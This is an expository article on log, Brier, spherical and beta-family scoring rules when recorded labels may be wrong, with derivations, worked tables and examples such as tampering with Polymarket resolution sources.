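# Log, Brier and bounded scoring rules when the ground truth may be wrong

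## Scoring rules, bounded and unbounded, and the ways labels go wrong

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a stated probability and an outcome and returns a number. Here that number is always a loss, so lower is better, although some of the literature flips the sign and calls it a reward. Weather services use scoring rules to check their forecasters, medical researchers use them to compare models of patients' risk, and machine-learning engineers use them to train and evaluate classifiers. All of these uses treat the recorded outcome as the true one, but some records, whether made by a person, a sensor or a program, are wrong.

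Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.999 and the event happens, but someone enters "no" in the answer key by mistake. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the recorded outcome, here 0.001, so the loss is 6.9. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the recorded outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so the loss is 0.998. Because the two scores use different scales, we can compare each loss with that of a forecaster who answers 0.5 every time, which is 0.69 per question under the log score and 0.25 under Brier. The loss from the one mislabeled question equals the loss from ten such answers under the log score and four under Brier. If the forecaster had said 0.999999, the log loss would have doubled to 13.8 and the Brier loss would hardly have changed.

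### Three rules and what they have in common

Write *p* for the stated probability of "yes". The log and Brier rules, and a less familiar one called the spherical rule, then look like this:

| Rule | Loss if the record is "yes" | Loss if the record is "no" | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −ln *p* | −ln(1 − *p*) | none |
| Brier | (1 − *p*)² | *p*² | 1 |
| Spherical | 1 − *p*/√(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²) | 1 − (1 − *p*)/√(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²) | 1 |

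The spherical rule rescales the forecast vector (*p*, 1 − *p*) to length one. Its tip then lies on a circle, or on a sphere when there are more than two classes, which gives the rule its name. The reward is the coordinate for the recorded outcome, and the loss is one minus the reward.

With several classes, the log loss is minus the logarithm of the recorded class's stated probability. The Brier loss is the sum over all classes of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. The spherical loss is found by dividing the recorded class's probability by the square root of the sum of all the squared probabilities, then subtracting the result from 1.

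The Brier and spherical scores are bounded, meaning that the penalty has a finite maximum, but the log score is not. Against a recorded "no", a forecast of 0.9 produces losses of 2.3 (log), 0.81 (Brier) and 0.89 (spherical), and a forecast of 0.99 produces 4.6, 0.98 and 0.99. At a forecast of exactly 1, the log loss is infinite, and a single such entry makes the dataset's average loss infinite. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the standard reference on the subject, allow a rule to become infinite only when the forecaster gave zero probability to the outcome that occurred.

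All three rules are strictly proper. Let *q* be the true probability of "yes". The expected loss of stating *p* is *q* times the loss for "yes" plus (1 − *q*) times the loss for "no", and a rule is strictly proper if this expected loss is lowest only when *p* = *q*. For Brier the proof takes two lines:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*

= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero only when *p* = *q*. This term is the excess loss from stating the wrong probability. The second term is the expected loss that even a perfect forecaster incurs because the event is uncertain. As Hoessly (2025) points out in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, the excess loss depends only on the size of the error, so a forecast that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected loss whether the true probability is 0.1 or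 0.5.

For the log score, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives *q*/*p* = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which again holds only at *p* = *q*. For the spherical score, the expected reward is the length of the true arrow's projection onto the direction of the stated arrow, which is greatest when the two point the same way. The rules differ in how steeply the excess loss rises as *p* moves away from *q*, especially near 0 and 1. Statisticians describe this steepness with a weight function over the probabilities from 0 to 1.

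A scoring rule can easily fail to be proper. One example is the absolute loss, the distance between *p* and the outcome. Its expected value is *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*), which is linear in *p*, so a report of 0 or 1 always minimizes it. Someone who believes that rain has a 70% chance expects a loss of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier wanted to stop this kind of behaviour. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained of forecasters "playing the system" and proposed a score that gave them no reason to. He summed over both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores ran from 0 to 2 and were twice the modern ones for a yes/no question. In his worked example, ten real forecasts scored 0.19, while stating the observed average of 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42. I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952. Leonard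 Savage made proper rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability in 1971, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts. In the 2007 journal version of their paper, Gneiting and Raftery extended the theory to practically any kind of outcome.

### Calibration, and the two jobs a score can do

A forecaster is calibrated when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, it snows on 90% of the days for which the forecast was 90% (*Proper Scoring Rules*, teaching notes, 2026). Brier also checked calibration in the 85 rain forecasts he tabulated, and found that it rained only about half the time when the forecaster had put the chance at 0.8 or more.

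Calibration and a good score are related but separate. A forecaster who gives the long-run average every day is calibrated but nearly useless, because the forecasts never distinguish one day from another. They lack what Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness, the concentration of the forecasts. A low Brier score also does not establish calibration. Hoessly simulated a group of patients most of whose risks were far from one half, and a model whose predictions were all 0.1 too high had a typical Brier score of 0.064. In another simulated group, with risks spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that predicted every patient's risk exactly scored 0.167. The worse model scored much better because its patients were easier to predict. Brier scores from different populations are therefore a poor guide to which model is better.

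Wrong labels also distort measured calibration, because we measure it by comparing forecasts with recorded outcomes. Suppose 2% of the entries in an answer key are wrong at random. If a forecaster correctly assigns a probability of 99.9% to each of a large set of events, the key will show only about 98% of them happening, and the forecaster will look overconfident.

The same formula can serve as a training loss or an evaluation score. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the average loss on labelled examples. Gneiting and Raftery call this estimation and explain that it works because, under any strictly proper rule, the parameters with the best average score approach the true ones as the sample grows. By the same argument, training on wrong labels with any strictly proper rule leads to the recorded frequencies instead of the true ones. In evaluation, the forecasts are fixed and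 the score only grades or ranks them.

A wrong label in training changes the model, which can also affect its forecasts for similar cases. In evaluation, the forecasts stay the same, but a wrong label changes how they compare, usually to the disadvantage of whichever forecaster was most confident of the truth. A team that distrusts its test labels more than its training labels may therefore have good reason to train with the log score and report the Brier score.

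### How labels go wrong

The simplest kind of label error is symmetric, meaning that every label has the same chance of being flipped, whatever the true answer or the details of the case. A typist who hits the wrong key once in a hundred entries makes symmetric errors, and so does a researcher who flips labels at random to test a method. The error rate ε describes this kind of error completely.

Class-dependent errors need more than one error rate, because the chance of a mistake depends on the true answer. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of images labelled by online crowd workers, who confuse classes that look alike. For a yes/no question, ε₁ is the chance that a true "yes" is recorded as "no", and ε₀ is the chance that a true "no" is recorded as "yes". A screening programme that misses a fifth of real cases and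 almost never raises a false alarm has ε₁ near 0.2 and ε₀ near zero. With more classes, the rates form a table with a row for each true class and a column for each recorded class.

Both of these descriptions treat all examples of a class alike, as *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) notes, but real annotators make more mistakes on hard cases. The standard example is medical imaging, where a faint tumour is more likely to get the wrong label than an obvious one, so ε₁ and ε₀ become functions of the image. Input-dependent error is probably the norm outside the laboratory. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cites a statistical test on Clothing1M, a widely used real-world dataset, that rejected the hypothesis that its label errors are independent of the input. The survey also observes that most of the theory of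 robust losses assumes this independence.

Learning from such data requires at least that ε₁ + ε₀ be less than 1, and if the error rates depend on the input, this must hold for every input. A true "yes" is recorded as "yes" with probability 1 − ε₁, and a true "no" is recorded as "yes" with probability ε₀. If ε₁ + ε₀ equals 1, these probabilities are equal and the label carries no information about the truth. If the sum is greater than 1, a true "no" is more likely to be recorded as "yes" than a true "yes" is.

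Some people choose which labels to corrupt. Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world events, has settled bets about the war in Ukraine using a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. On 15 November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, someone edited the map to show a Russian advance on the city of Myrnohrad that had not happened. The advance disappeared from the map after the bet resolved. Responsible Statecraft reports that the institute issued a statement about the edit two days later but did not mention gambling. We could learn very little about an episode like this from an error rate averaged over all the institute's maps, because whoever made the edit picked the place and time. Random errors don't depend on what anyone forecast, but a person with money at stake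 gains most by faking an outcome that nearly everyone has ruled out, which is where the log score is steepest.

### A wrong label or an unlikely event

An event with a probability of 0.999 fails to happen once in a thousand times. When it fails, the correct label is "no", and a forecaster who gave it 0.999 still takes a log loss of 6.9. The loss would be the same if the event had happened and a typing error had recorded it as "no", so the score can't distinguish the two cases.

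If the true answer to every question in one set is "yes" but 1% of the answers are recorded wrongly, the record shows 99% "yes". A perfect record of events that each have a 99% chance shows the same thing, so more data of the same sort does not help tell the two cases apart. Hoessly's remark that nobody can observe an individual patient's true probability applies strongly here, because the only evidence of that probability is the outcome, and the recorded outcome may be wrong.

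With some outside knowledge of the error rate, we can estimate how likely a recorded "no" is to be a mistake by comparing that rate with the chance that the event really failed to happen. Suppose a million events each have a true probability of 0.999, so that about 1,000 of them fail to happen. If 1% of labels are wrong, the record will contain roughly 9,990 false "no" entries and 990 genuine ones, so about nine in ten are mistakes. If only one label in 10,000 is wrong, there will be about 100 false entries and 1,000 genuine ones, so about one in eleven is a mistake.

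Independent evidence about the single case can also settle it. In April 2026, a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport that Polymarket used to settle bets on Paris weather recorded an abrupt spike. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes a trader who staked $119 on the temperature passing the equivalent of 64 degrees Fahrenheit that day and made a profit of $21,398. Those odds imply a probability of about 0.6%. A forecaster who gave that probability would have taken a log loss of 5.2 and a Brier loss of 0.99.

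A freak pocket of warm air would have left the same entry in the record as a hairdryer held to the sensor. The case for tampering relied on other evidence. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had registered the spike, and local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, add that the national weather service filed a formal complaint and that bets on unexpected spikes had paid off twice that month. When these reports appeared, police had not established what had happened.

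A bounded rule reduces the penalty from a wrong label, but it reduces the penalty from a genuine surprise by exactly as much, which complicates the choice of rule. If the forecaster was too sure, the large penalty was deserved, and a bounded rule removes part of it.

### Bounded does not mean noise-tolerant

A cap on the penalty limits the effect of any one bad label, but a bounded rule can still give a different answer with bad labels than without them. A loss is noise-tolerant if its best classifier stays the same when labels contain errors of some stated kind. Most noise-tolerant losses are not strictly proper.

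Symmetric label errors don't change which forecast is best under the absolute loss, because its two possible values for a given forecast, *p* and 1 − *p*, always add up to 1. If the errors flip a fraction ε of the labels, a forecast whose expected loss was *L* now has an expected loss of (1 − ε)*L* + ε(1 − *L*), which equals ε + (1 − 2ε)*L*. For any ε below one half, this increases with *L*, so the forecast that was best before is still best. The argument fails for the Brier score because its two values, *p*² and (1 − *p*)², do not add up to a constant. For an event that is certain to happen, with 10% of labels flipped, the best report is still 1 under the absolute loss but drops to 0.9 under both the Brier score and the unbounded log score.

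The formal guarantees of noise tolerance are also limited. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) proves them only for losses that satisfy a special condition, and only when the error rate is below 1 − 1/*K* for symmetric errors among *K* classes, or below one half for class-dependent errors. Only the proof for input-dependent errors uses an upper limit on the loss, and it also requires the best model to be able to reach zero loss on clean data.

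## What every strictly proper rule learns from wrong labels

Suppose that an event has a true probability *q* and that a careless clerk flips a fraction ε of the labels at random. A "yes" can then enter the record in two ways. Either the event happened and the clerk got it right, which has probability (1 − ε)*q*, or it did not happen and the clerk got it wrong, which has probability ε(1 − *q*). The sum is the recorded probability, written *q̃*:

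*q̃* = (1 − ε)*q* + ε(1 − *q*) = ε + (1 − 2ε)*q*.

*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) credits this formula to a 2013 paper by Natarajan and colleagues. If ε is 0.1, an event with a true probability of 0.7 has a recorded probability of 0.66. Subtracting one half from both sides gives *q̃* − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(*q* − ½), so the errors multiply every probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε. A probability of one half stays the same, and every recorded probability lies between ε and 1 − ε.

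Anyone who trains or grades on these labels is working with an expected loss that has *q̃* where *q* should be. For a stated probability *p*, the two expected losses and their derivatives are:

| Rule | Expected loss on recorded labels | Derivative with respect to *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Log | −*q̃* ln *p* − (1 − *q̃*) ln(1 − *p*) | (*p* − *q̃*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)) |
| Brier | *q̃*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q̃*)*p*² | 2(*p* − *q̃*) |

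Both derivatives are negative below *q̃*, zero at *q̃* and positive above it, so both losses are lowest at *q̃*, not *q*. Every other strictly proper rule, bounded or not, has its minimum there too. Meteorologists have the same problem when they check forecasts against imperfect instruments. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, concludes that proper rules favour good forecasts of the observations rather than of the truth. For measured quantities such as temperature, *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) notes that noisy observations generally favour forecasts that spread their probability over a wider range.

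### Uneven errors and more than two classes

If the chance of a mistake depends on the true answer, the two routes to a recorded "yes" have different error rates, ε₁ for a true "yes" and ε₀ for a true "no". The same addition, which *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) sets out line by line, now gives

*q̃* = (1 − ε₁)*q* + ε₀(1 − *q*) = ε₀ + (1 − ε₀ − ε₁)*q*.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that this also holds for each input when both error rates vary with the input. When the two rates differ, the errors need not pull probabilities towards one half. For example, if a screening programme misses a fifth of real cases and raises no false alarms, then *q̃* = 0.8*q*, and a model that fits the programme's records perfectly will understate every patient's risk by a fifth.

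With *K* classes, the recorded probability of a class is a sum over the true classes, each term being the probability of that true class times the chance that the record turns it into the class in question. The sum simplifies if mistakes fall evenly on the *K* − 1 wrong classes. Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, derive a formula that is equivalent to

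*q̃ₖ* = (1 − λ)*qₖ* + λ/*K*, where λ = ε*K*/(*K* − 1).

The recorded distribution is therefore a mixture of the true distribution and a uniform one. With ten classes and an error rate of 0.3, the uniform part has weight one third, and a class with a true probability of 0.9 has a recorded probability of about 0.63.

Some labelling procedures distort forecasts in the opposite direction from random flips, which make them too cautious. Suppose that 70% of qualified annotators would call an image malignant, and that the dataset stores the majority vote of three of them. The vote is "malignant" 78% of the time, and almost always with a large enough panel. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) treats the distribution of annotators' opinions as the truth in such cases. By that standard, fitting a strictly proper loss to the votes converges on the wrong target and makes the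 forecasts too confident.

### What the errors leave intact

A distorted probability may still be good enough to pick the right class. Olmin and Lindsten worked out when this holds for a model with unlimited data and enough flexibility to match any *q̃*. The label error rate can vary from input to input, but at each input it must be the same for every true class and below (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is one half for a yes/no question. Mistakes must also fall evenly on the wrong classes.

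Under these assumptions, the most likely class stays the same, because blending with a uniform distribution shrinks the differences between class probabilities but never reverses them. The average entropy, a measure of how uncertain the forecasts are, goes up. The blend is not calibrated for the true labels, because the top class's true probability is never lower than its recorded probability and is higher wherever the errors change it. Among cases where the model gives its top class 0.8, it will therefore be right more than 80% of the time.

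In a small demonstration, Olmin and Lindsten used the log loss to train two neural networks on 5,000 points arranged in circles, one of them with 20% of the labels flipped. On clean test data, the network trained with flipped labels had an accuracy of 0.984, compared with 0.992 for the other, but its predictions were visibly less certain across the plane. Judged by accuracy alone, the flips would have seemed to matter little. Noise-tolerant losses don't solve this problem, because they also preserve accuracy without guaranteeing calibration.

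The result about the most likely class breaks down when the error rate depends on the class. In the screening example, *q̃* passes one half only when *q* passes 0.625. A patient with a true risk of 0.6 is more likely ill than not, yet has a recorded risk of 0.48, and even a perfect fit to the records will classify this patient as healthy. For a yes/no question, the most likely answer survives if

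(ε₁ − ε₀) / ((2*q* − 1)(1 − ε₀ − ε₁)) < 1,

a condition that comes from Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*. It always holds when the two rates are equal and below one half. When they differ, it is hardest to meet for cases near an even chance. More data of the same kind will not repair the damage. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that the best classifier is recoverable without knowledge of the error rates only when there are two equally common classes. Olmin and Lindsten escape this result because assuming even errors is already a form of knowledge about them.

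Even when positive and negative labels are flipped at the same rate ε, only decisions made at a threshold of one half are unaffected. Menon and colleagues show that the true probability of a positive label exceeds a threshold *t* exactly when the probability of a positive recorded label exceeds *t* + ε(1 − 2*t*). If a doctor treats anyone with a risk above 10%, using a model that learned from records with 5% of labels flipped, the equivalent threshold on the model's output is 14%. A patient with a true risk of 8% gets a forecast of 12.2%, so a doctor who keeps to the 10% threshold will treat this patient unnecessarily. If ε varies between patients, no single adjusted threshold works for all of them.

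### The price of reporting the true probability

Imagine now a forecaster who knows *q* and reports it, while someone grades the forecasts against the faulty record. The best possible report is *q̃*, so the forecaster incurs an excess loss. Under the Brier score this is the squared distance between the two, and since *q̃* − *q* = ε(1 − 2*q*), the excess loss is

ε²(1 − 2*q*)².

It can never be more than ε², however extreme the true probability.

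Under the log score the excess loss is

*q̃* ln(*q̃*/*q*) + (1 − *q̃*) ln((1 − *q̃*)/(1 − *q*)).

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from *q̃* to *q*. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that *q̃* and *q* give to each recorded outcome, weighted by the frequencies in the record. It is zero if the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. As *q* approaches 0, *q̃* approaches ε, so the first term behaves like ε ln(ε/*q*) and grows without limit. Each further tenfold drop in *q* adds about 2.3ε. The same happens as *q* approaches 1.

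Both formulas are Bregman divergences, meaning each is the gap between a convex curve and one of its tangent lines. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) shows that the excess loss of any proper rule has this form, with a different curve for each rule. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (2024) gives the multiclass versions, which are the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the log rule and the squared distance between the two lists of probabilities for the Brier rule. For a yes/no question, the log excess is at least twice the Brier excess because of Pinsker's inequality, one of the bounds discussed in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (2018).

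With 2% of labels flipped, the forecaster who reports *q* pays:

| True probability *q* | Recorded probability *q̃* | Brier excess | Log excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.0003 | 0.0014 |
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.0004 | 0.013 |
| 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.0004 | 0.044 |
| 0.000001 | 0.020 | 0.0004 | 0.18 |

For *q* = 0.001, even the best report incurs a loss of about 0.021 under Brier and 0.102 under the log score. The excess from reporting the true probability is 2% of that loss under Brier and 43% under the log score.

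A forecaster who wants a good log score consequently has a reason to stay away from the extremes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, prove this in an appendix. One could object that near-certain questions are rare in practice, so they chose a setting in which such questions really are rare, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster who reports every true probability has an expected log loss of ½ + ε. Another forecaster clips every report to the range from *t* to 1 − *t*, and has an expected loss of

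½ + ε − *t*(1 + 2ε) − ln(1 − *t*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best limit, *t* = 2ε/(1 + 2ε). Clipping there lowers the loss by 2ε − ln(1 + 2ε), which is positive for every error rate between 0 and one half. With 2% errors, the best limit is 0.038 and the loss falls by 0.0008, compared with an average loss of 0.52. The gain would be larger on a question set with more near-certainties. An error rate of 2% is realistic. The same paper cites a retrieval system, based on the search engine Perplexity, that made mistakes in 1% to 5% of cases when settling machine-written questions.

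Paleka and colleagues conclude from this that label noise makes scoring rules "not strictly proper". More precisely, the log and Brier scores both remain strictly proper, but for the recorded outcome rather than the true one. The best clipping limit in their example is the same under both rules, because a forecaster who clips gives one report, *t*, to every question with a true probability below *t*, and the best single report for a group of questions under any strictly proper rule is their average recorded probability. The rules differ only in how much they reward clipping. At 2% errors, clipping improves the Brier score by about 0.00002 on an average of 0.173, or roughly 0.01%, compared with 0.15% for the log score. Brier therefore also rewards forecasters for shading their reports, but so little that few would bother. Removing the distortion entirely requires an estimate of ε.

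### When the choice of rule matters

With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the rules all lead to the same *q̃*, so the choice between them would not matter. Similarly, Patton (2014) proves in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* that all proper rules rank two forecasts alike if both come from correct models without estimation error and one forecaster has all the information that the other has. Real projects rarely meet all these conditions, and if any of them fails, the ranking can depend on the rule.

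The most basic problem is a model that cannot represent *q̃*. *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, 2015) fits a one-parameter logistic curve to simulated data whose true curve has a different shape. Even with a million observations and no label errors, the fitted slope is 0.60 under the log score, 0.51 under Brier and 0.45 under the spherical score. For an input of 2, the log fit predicts a probability of 0.77 and the spherical fit 0.71, but the true probability is 0.65. In another simulation with a symmetric design, all three slopes are within 0.01 of each other, so a limited model does not always make the rules disagree.

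Wrong labels can make a model that was exactly right for the true labels wrong for the recorded ones. A logistic curve runs all the way to 0 and 1, but with symmetric errors the recorded probabilities level off at ε and 1 − ε. A logistic model therefore can't match them everywhere, and the scoring rule determines where it fits badly. Under symmetric errors, a limited model can even pick the wrong class as the most likely. Cannings and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in a problem where one class was nine times as common as the other. Given enough data, two flexible methods came close to the lowest possible error rate, 7.0%. Linear discriminant analysis models each class as a normal distribution and separates the classes with a straight boundary, and its error rate stayed well above that. It doesn't train on any of the scoring rules discussed here, but the result shows that symmetry does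 little to protect a rigid model.

Elliott and colleagues favour the log score when the model is correct and the data are limited. Minimizing it is maximum likelihood estimation, which uses a sample most efficiently. The model must be correct for the recorded labels, though, so this advantage is least secure when labels are wrong.

Large neural networks have the opposite weakness, since they can memorize individual wrong labels. Olmin and Lindsten used the log loss to train networks on handwritten digits with label error rates of 0.3 and 0.5. Within 500 passes through the data, the networks reproduced almost every training label, including the wrong ones, while their accuracy on clean test images fell. Engineers commonly stop training early to avoid this, hoping that the model's predictions are near *q̃* at that point. The result then depends on how the predictions change during training,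 which varies with the loss, as well as on where they would eventually settle.

With a small test set, luck can decide which forecaster scores better. Suppose a test has 50 questions, each with a true probability of 0.001, and the answer key has 2% errors. One forecaster reports 0.001 throughout and another reports 0.021. There is about a 35% chance that the key contains no "yes", in which case the first forecaster wins by 0.020 per question under the log score. A single false "yes" puts the second ahead by 0.041 per question. Under the Brier score, the margin is about 0.0004 per question in both cases. If these questions were part of a larger and more varied test, one wrong label could decide the overall log ranking but would be much less likely to decide the Brier ranking.

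Uneven errors weaken the case for Brier somewhat. Consider many events with a true probability of 0.001 and an average label error rate of 2%. If the errors are spread evenly, reporting the true probability instead of the probability of a positive label raises the expected loss by 0.0004 under Brier and 0.044 under the log score, a ratio of about 110. If all the errors fall in a tenth of the cases, the error rate there is 20%. The average added loss then rises tenfold under Brier, to 0.004, because it depends on the square of the error rate. Under the log score it only doubles, to 0.089, so the ratio falls to about 22.

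## How each rule treats probabilities near zero and one

The log and Brier scores differ mostly in the tails, where probabilities are close to 0 or 1. A weight function describes this difference exactly and shows whether a rule is bounded.

### Weight functions

The slopes of the expected Brier and log losses, 2(*p* − *q*) and (*p* − *q*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)), are each *p* − *q* times a positive factor that depends only on the forecast. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, show that every smooth proper rule has a slope of this form, (*p* − *q*)*w*(*p*). They credit the most general version of the result to Schervish (1989). The factor *w* is the weight function. If a perfect forecast scores zero, *w* determines the losses completely:

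loss if the record is "yes" = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − *t*) *w*(*t*) d*t*

loss if the record is "no" = ∫₀ᵖ *t* *w*(*t*) d*t*.

| Rule | Weight *w*(*t*) | At 0.5 | At 0.1 | At 0.001 | Total area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)) | 4 | 11.1 | 1,001 | infinite |
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Spherical | 1/(*t*² + (1 − *t*)²)^(3/2) | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2 |

Suppose there is one doctor for every threshold *t* from 0 to 1, who treats each patient whose stated risk is above *t* and loses *t* for a needless treatment and 1 − *t* for a missed case. A doctor with a threshold of 10% therefore counts a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless treatment. A proper scoring rule adds up all these doctors' losses, weighting each by *w*(*t*), as Buja and colleagues prove. The Brier score gives every doctor the same weight, while the log score gives a doctor with a threshold of 0.001 about 250 times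 the weight of one with a threshold of 0.5.

The shape of *w* also determines whether a rule penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. If the true probability is 0.9, forecasts of 0.85 and 0.95 both have an excess Brier loss of 0.0025. Under the log score, the excess loss is 0.011 for 0.85 and 0.021 for 0.95, because the weight rises as the probability approaches 1. The spherical weight falls as the probability approaches 1, so the excess loss is slightly higher for 0.85, at 0.0019, than for 0.95, at 0.0015. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves that the same pattern holds for any two equal and opposite errors, unless the true probability is one half. Symmetric label errors make a truthful forecaster look overconfident, which is the error that the log score penalises more.

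### When the penalty has a limit

The loss for a recorded "yes" rises to the integral of (1 − *t*)*w*(*t*) from 0 to 1 as the forecast falls to 0. The loss for a recorded "no" rises to the integral of *t* *w*(*t*) over the same range as the forecast rises to 1. These two maximum losses add up to the total area under *w*, so a rule is bounded exactly when that area is finite. If *w* is symmetric about one half, the largest possible loss is half the area, which is 1 for both the Brier and spherical rules.

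The log weight is close to 1/*t* near zero. The area under it between a small number δ and one half is ln((1 − δ)/δ), which grows without limit as δ approaches zero. A weight that behaves like 1/*t*ᵏ near zero has a finite area under it for any *k* below 1. A rule can therefore put far more weight on the tails than Brier does and still have a maximum penalty.

Buja and colleagues propose a family of rules that covers this middle ground. Its weight function is

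*w*(*t*) = *t*^(α−1) (1 − *t*)^(β−1),

which has the shape of the beta distribution in statistics, so they call it the beta family. With α and β equal, the family works like a dial. Setting both to 0 gives the log score, and setting both to 1 gives a constant weight of 1, which is the Brier score divided by two. Every setting above 0 is bounded. Higher settings shift the weight towards the middle, and in the limit the rule only counts how often the forecast was on the wrong side of one half. Below 0 the tails get even more weight than under the log score. A setting of −½ corresponds to the loss behind boosting, a method that builds a strong classifier out of many weak ones.

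At ½ the weight is 1/√(*t*(1 − *t*)), and the losses are

"yes": arcsin √(1 − *p*) − √(*p*(1 − *p*))

"no": arcsin √*p* − √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

The area under this weight is π, so the largest loss is π/2, or about 1.57. A forecast of 0.001 for an event recorded as "yes" loses about as much as five forecasts of 0.5 under this halfway rule, ten under the log score and four under Brier.

Unequal values of α and β are useful when one threshold matters most. With α = 1 and β = 3, the weight centres on 0.25, which is the right threshold when a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. Buja and colleagues expect this tailoring to help rigid models most, since a flexible model can fit well at every threshold at once.

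### How hard one label pulls on a model

A classifier usually computes an unrestricted number *z*, called the logit, and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Training nudges *z* in the direction that reduces the loss, by an amount proportional to the slope of the loss with respect to *z*. Because *p* changes with *z* at the rate *p*(1 − *p*), the slope for a "yes" label has size

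*p*(1 − *p*)² *w*(*p*).

This comes to 1 − *p* for the log score, 2*p*(1 − *p*)² for Brier, and √*p* (1 − *p*)^(3/2) for the halfway rule. For a label of "yes", the numbers are:

| Forecast *p* | Log loss | Log slope | Brier loss | Brier slope | Halfway loss | Halfway slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.162 | 0.95 | 0.270 |
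| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 1.37 | 0.099 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1.51 | 0.032 |

Under the log score, the slope of the loss with respect to the forecast's log-odds grows steadily in size as the forecast moves away from the label, approaching 1. Under Brier, it peaks at 0.30, when the forecast gives the label a probability of one third, and then falls almost to zero. When that probability is 0.001, the log slope is 500 times the Brier slope. Doubling the Brier loss, which makes the two slopes equal at 0.5, still leaves the log slope 250 times as large.

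A "yes" label on a case that the model puts at 0.001 therefore has almost no effect on a model trained with Brier. This helps if the label is a typing error, but it makes the model very slow to learn if the model is wrong. With small steps of gradient descent on one such label, getting from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 65 times as many steps under Brier as under the log score, while getting there from 0.1 takes only three times as many.

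Brier reduces the influence of all cases in the tails, correctly labelled or not, and leaves more of the model's fit to cases with middling forecasts. This matters when different cases share the same parameters, or when training stops before the model has settled. Brier does not discount wrong labels relative to right ones, because the balance between "yes" and "no" labels at a given forecast is the same under every proper rule. A "no" label pulls against a "yes" label with a slope of size *p*²(1 − *p*)*w*(*p*), and the ratio of the "yes" pull to the "no" pull is (1 − *p*)/*p* because *w* cancels. At a forecast of 0.001, one "yes" therefore balances 999 "no" labels, and the forecast eventually settles at the recorded probability under every proper rule.

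### What the neglect costs when labels are right

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.0001 and a forecaster says 0.01. An insurer that owes $1 million if the event happens should charge $100 to break even, but this forecast implies a premium of $10,000. The excess Brier loss is only 0.0099², or about 0.0001. A forecast of 0.51 when the true probability is 0.50 has about the same excess loss, and few people would notice or care about that error.

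The excess log loss from the hundredfold overestimate is 0.0095, nearly 50 times the excess from an error of the same size at one half. Anyone who forecasts rare disasters, fraud or equipment failures needs a score that registers such errors. On a test that mixes rare and ordinary events, the Brier differences on the rare events would be too small to affect the overall result.

The log score penalizes underestimating a small probability more than overestimating it. If the true probability is 0.01 and the forecast is 0.0001, the excess log loss is 0.036, almost four times what it would be if the two numbers were swapped. The Brier excess is about 0.0001 in both cases. The log score's asymmetry makes sense for an insurer, because charging far too little can cause bankruptcy, while charging too much only loses customers.

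### The dispute over tiny probabilities

The economist Reinhard Selten considered the log score's sensitivity to small probabilities a defect. Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, defends the quadratic rule, which is the Brier score up to scale. One of his complaints about the log score is that it makes giving zero probability to something extremely improbable "an unforgivable sin", because if it happens, no later success can repair the average.

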